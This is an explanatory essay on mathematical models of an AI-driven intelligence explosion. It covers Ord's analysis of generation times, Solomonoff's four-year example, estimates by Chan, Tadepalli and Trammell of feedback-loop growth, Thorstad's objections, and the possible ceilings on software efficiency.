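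Companies can also move their chips to other work. The 25-fold growth figure in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that research keeps a constant share of inference compute. If a company's inference compute grows 2.5-fold but the research share falls from 20% to 10% because the company sells the rest to customers, the compute for research grows only 1.25-fold. Raising the share speeds up growth only temporarily, because the share can't go above 100%. Revenue from selling compute pays for next year's chips, which partly offsets the loss to research.

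Software quality depends on all the research done so far. In the equation Tadepalli uses, quality raised to the power β grows in proportion to cumulative research effort, adjusted for duplication. In the simplest case, λ and β both equal 1, and a fixed staff adds the same amount to quality every year, so quality grows linearly. If AI does the research and better software allows more of it, each gain adds to the next year's effort, and quality grows exponentially.

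### Improvement comes in rounds

With full automation and a fixed number of chips, the usual equation for the software feedback loop is

dA/dt = k A^p, where p = 1 + λ − β

*A* is software quality. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1 (equivalently, if r is above 1), *A* reaches infinity at a definite date. Software quality cannot actually become infinite, so the equation must stop describing reality by then.

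Ord objects that this equation compounds continuously, as if every tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next one, whereas real improvement comes in rounds. Microphone feedback also builds up in rounds, because the sound has to travel from the speaker back to the microphone each time. At a distance of 30 metres, each round takes about a tenth of a second, so treating the rise as smooth introduces little error. A round of AI development can take months, so the same approximation may be less accurate there.

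For example, when p is 2, k is 1 and *A* starts at 1, *A* reaches infinity at time 1 in the continuous equation. If improvement instead comes in rounds that each take one unit of time, *A* has only reached 2 by then, and the next four rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite after every round.

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and proves that growth reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions both hold:

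- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- The improvements add up to more than any fixed limit.

Shrinking the time each round of improvement takes is not enough by itself to produce infinite progress in a finite time. If rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite, however much each round achieves. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total is finite, at about 100 years, and even a tiny improvement in each round is enough for progress to become infinite by then.

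This example also shows why the theorem is a poor guide to danger. With improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the second process adds only about 14 to *A* after a million rounds. A process that doubles *A* every three months never reaches infinity, but it would transform the world long before the second process did.

Doubling time can fall while generation time stays the same. A company whose rounds always take three months could double its software quality in one round and multiply it by 64 in a later one, which would cut its doubling time from three months to two weeks. Growth rates can also keep rising without the quantity ever becoming infinite. If *A* grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year and still be finite at every later date.

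### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff's example from 1985 meets both of Ord's conditions. Computing speed doubles in two years. AI researchers, who run on those computers, then think twice as fast and achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

The table compares this with a version in which no round can take less than three months.

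| Doubling | Time it takes | Completed in year | Time with a three-month minimum | Completed in year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 1 year | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 6 months | 3.5 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 3 months | 3.75 |
| 5th | 6 weeks | 3.88 | 3 months | 4 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 3 months | 5.25 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes before year 4 | 3 months | 7.75 |

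With the minimum, growth settles at four doublings, or 16-fold, a year. Computing speed would still rise about 540-million-fold in the first ten years, compared with 32-fold if it kept doubling every two years.

The 16-fold rate depends on each round producing a doubling. If each produced a tripling, growth would settle at 81-fold a year, and if each achieved more than the last, growth would keep accelerating. Solomonoff's example also assumes that faster thinking is enough to make faster chips. This is optimistic, because chipmakers have needed more and more researchers and money for each doubling, and new factories take years to build.

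The same change can be made to the calculation by Chan and colleagues, in which software improves through nine doublings in 17 months. Their figures give a p of 1.39. Suppose improvements take effect only at the end of each three-month round, so that the quality at the start of a round determines how much the round adds. Then

next *A* = *A* + 0.405 × *A*^1.39

Starting from 1, *A* is about 18 after 18 months, 109 after two years and nearly 2,000 after 30 months. Nine doublings, or a 512-fold improvement, therefore take ten rounds (30 months), compared with 17 months in the continuous version, which reaches infinity at about 19 months. Waiting for each round delays the explosion by roughly a year but doesn't prevent it, and the tenth round alone multiplies quality fivefold.

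### How short could a round get?

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can already rewrite, in seconds, the software that organises its work, but the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

According to Chan and colleagues, training runs may be the most important delay, since they can take three months or more. Developers could improve one model repeatedly after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given ability with less training. It is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would at least provide reported figures in place of guesses.

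If rounds have a minimum length, Ord expects an explosion to pass through several phases. Progress first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster exponential rate once they reach that minimum, and levels off near some ceiling. Only the accelerating phase resembles the usual equation. Progress could be dangerous even without accelerating further. If AI sped up progress tenfold and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of ordinary AI progress.

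### More workers or better ones?

Most of these models describe a growing workforce rather than a more intelligent one, so Ord regards them as something of a lower bound. But Ord also thinks their predictions could be too high, because even unlimited computing might not make AI good at tasks where nobody can score the results automatically. Efficiency could then rise sharply while AI remained poor at choosing research directions.

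Some measures of ability can even reach infinity without a remarkable change in the AI. Suppose an AI makes a mistake once in 100 tasks, later once in 10,000, and finally never. The average number of tasks between mistakes has gone to infinity, but the AI's success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizons behave somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

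In Tadepalli's model, the fixed supply of chips limits how much greater capability alone can add. For example, a company might have 1,000 researchers and enough chips to supply the work of another 4,000. Once AI can do 80% of the tasks, learning to do the rest adds nothing, because the company already has the full benefit of 5,000 workers. More efficient software would raise that limit.

However, this conclusion depends on treating capability as the ability to do a task at all. A reader of an earlier model of the feedback loop suggested that, a few months into an explosion, the best AI might instead make advances that no number of human-level researchers could match. Someone who had memorised and understood the whole internet would approach research in a way nobody had tried, and might find many easy discoveries that everyone else had missed. Estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find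 would then be too pessimistic, because they are based on human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give some support to this view. Human researchers differ only modestly in brain size and years of education, but in some fields the most exceptional are hundreds of times as productive as their peers. Citations, the most obvious measure of productivity, probably exaggerate the differences, since famous researchers attract more of them for the same work.

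One of the model's developers agreed that smarter AI would probably drive most of the progress, and defended treating greater ability as equivalent to extra copies. The method makes this conversion over small differences in ability, where it makes sense. If, for illustration, one standard deviation of ability is worth three times as many researchers and speeds up progress 1.5-fold, then six standard deviations are worth 3⁶ = 729 times as many researchers and speed up progress 1.5⁶ ≈ 11-fold. In reality, 729 times as many researchers might not achieve that speedup, but the forecast is still right if each step in ability speeds up progress by the same factor as the one before.

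The method is reasonable, but its inputs are weak. The developer's main assumption was that ten times as much effective training compute makes researchers four times as productive, while another calculation gave only 2.2 times. Both estimates rely on differences between people. If the benefit of greater intelligence grows beyond the human range, as the reader suggested and the developer thought possible, both estimates could be too low.

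### How many researchers can work at once?

Extra copies also stop helping once there are more of them than existing tools and organisation can keep usefully busy. For Trammell, the result of automation therefore depends on how quickly that limit rises:

| Growth in the number who can usefully work at once | Result of the feedback loop |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the AI workforce | The usual models still apply |
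| Slower than the workforce but faster than technology | Progress explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Progress gets faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory can usefully employ 100 times as many AI researchers as it has. Its AI workforce grows eightfold a year, while the number it can usefully employ grows threefold. The workforce therefore gains on that limit by a factor of 2.7 each year and reaches it after 4.7 years. From then on, useful effort grows threefold a year, even if the chips can run more copies.

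An estimate of r below 1 still rules out an explosion with a fixed supply of chips, but an estimate above 1 no longer guarantees one. We can learn little about this limit from past data because, in Trammell's view, it has usually grown at least as fast as the number of researchers.

Researchers have to decide what to test based on earlier results, because no number of chips could run every possible experiment at once. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with 10 trillion parameters could take 2^(10 trillion) forms. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

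Some of the calculations in training also have to happen in order. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. This gives a physical reason for Ord's minimum generation time.

Automating research has some advantages beyond a larger workforce. Trammell mentions that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found rival companies, which in some growth models could greatly speed up technological progress. AI could also become smarter or more varied in its approach. Those gains would be more valuable if there were a limit to how many AI researchers a company could use, because better copies could still help after more copies stopped helping.

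### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most general argument against explosive growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI might approach human intelligence, but doubts that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. In one model of such growth, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

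Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, partly because rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model predicted that world population, which had been growing faster than exponentially, would become infinite by 2026. It is now about eight billion, and the UN projected in 2019 that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord replies to this kind of example that a model can fit well for a while without fitting forever. Exponential equations describe the start of many processes that later level off. For AI, the important question is how much improvement comes before that happens.

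Thorstad also criticises the evidence for acceleration. Chalmers argued that a modest rise in intelligence would bring at least as large a rise in the ability to design intelligent systems, citing the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person could. Thorstad answers that one example from early computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the pattern will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

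Ord's mathematics supports this objection. Whether growth reaches infinity depends on the whole future course of improvement, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. For the same reason, weak returns now wouldn't prove that an explosion is impossible.

Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find, but acknowledges that many defenders of the intelligence explosion hypothesis already build this into their models. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when compounded over many rounds, so the objection is strongest against growth across many orders of magnitude.

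Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is weaker against a limited explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. That limit would rule out Bostrom's curve, but it would still allow a century of progress in a decade.

Physical limits are a serious obstacle to unending growth in hardware. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits were only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. A software feedback loop avoids these obstacles but has other limits.

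Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. A review that Thorstad cites found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

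But the shape of such a line depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord explains. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 100 points a year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.8 each year. Its progress is linear in rating but exponential in odds, and neither scale is obviously the right one. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also leaves unclear what defenders mean by a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person. Counting equivalent researchers avoids part of the problem, since a thousand researchers can at least be compared with a hundred.

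Thorstad's arguments give reason to doubt growth across many orders of magnitude. They weaken MacAskill and Moorhouse's conclusion much less, because the pair's conservative scenario does not require growth to accelerate. Thorstad objects that intelligence doubling every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold. But at the eightfold yearly growth that current evidence supports, the number of AI copies grows a thousandfold in three years and four months.

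### Where is the ceiling?

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison, AI's learning efficiency could improve 100,000-fold, or nearly 17 doublings, before it matches the human brain's. They expect the true ceiling to be much higher, partly because brains can't use every method that computers can. For example, a neural network can use the same learned connections to recognise an edge anywhere in a picture, whereas a brain has to learn separate connections for each place.

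The comparison assumes that a model as capable as a person takes 10²⁹ operations to train, about 200 times as many as Grok 4. If such a model takes only 10²⁷, its training efficiency could rise 1,000-fold, or double ten times, before matching a person's. The sooner a model reaches human capability, the less room is left for this kind of improvement. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before a child begins to learn, while a new model usually starts from random numbers.

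Under the square-root rule, a 100,000-fold gain in training efficiency would let the same chips run about 316 (√100,000) times as many copies. If there were room for only a 1,000-fold gain, they could run about 32 times as many. Both are below the 600-fold rise in research effort that MacAskill and Moorhouse say a century of progress in a decade would require. If software stopped improving at human efficiency, reaching 600-fold would therefore also take more chips or smarter models, unless other improvements reduced the compute needed to run each model.

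Progress could also stop before AI reaches the limits of intelligence or computing. Ord lists several lower limits, including the best that a neural network can do and a lack of data about skills that people rarely put into words. The first AI to improve itself might also have weaknesses that it can't overcome, so explosions that began with different systems could end at very different levels.
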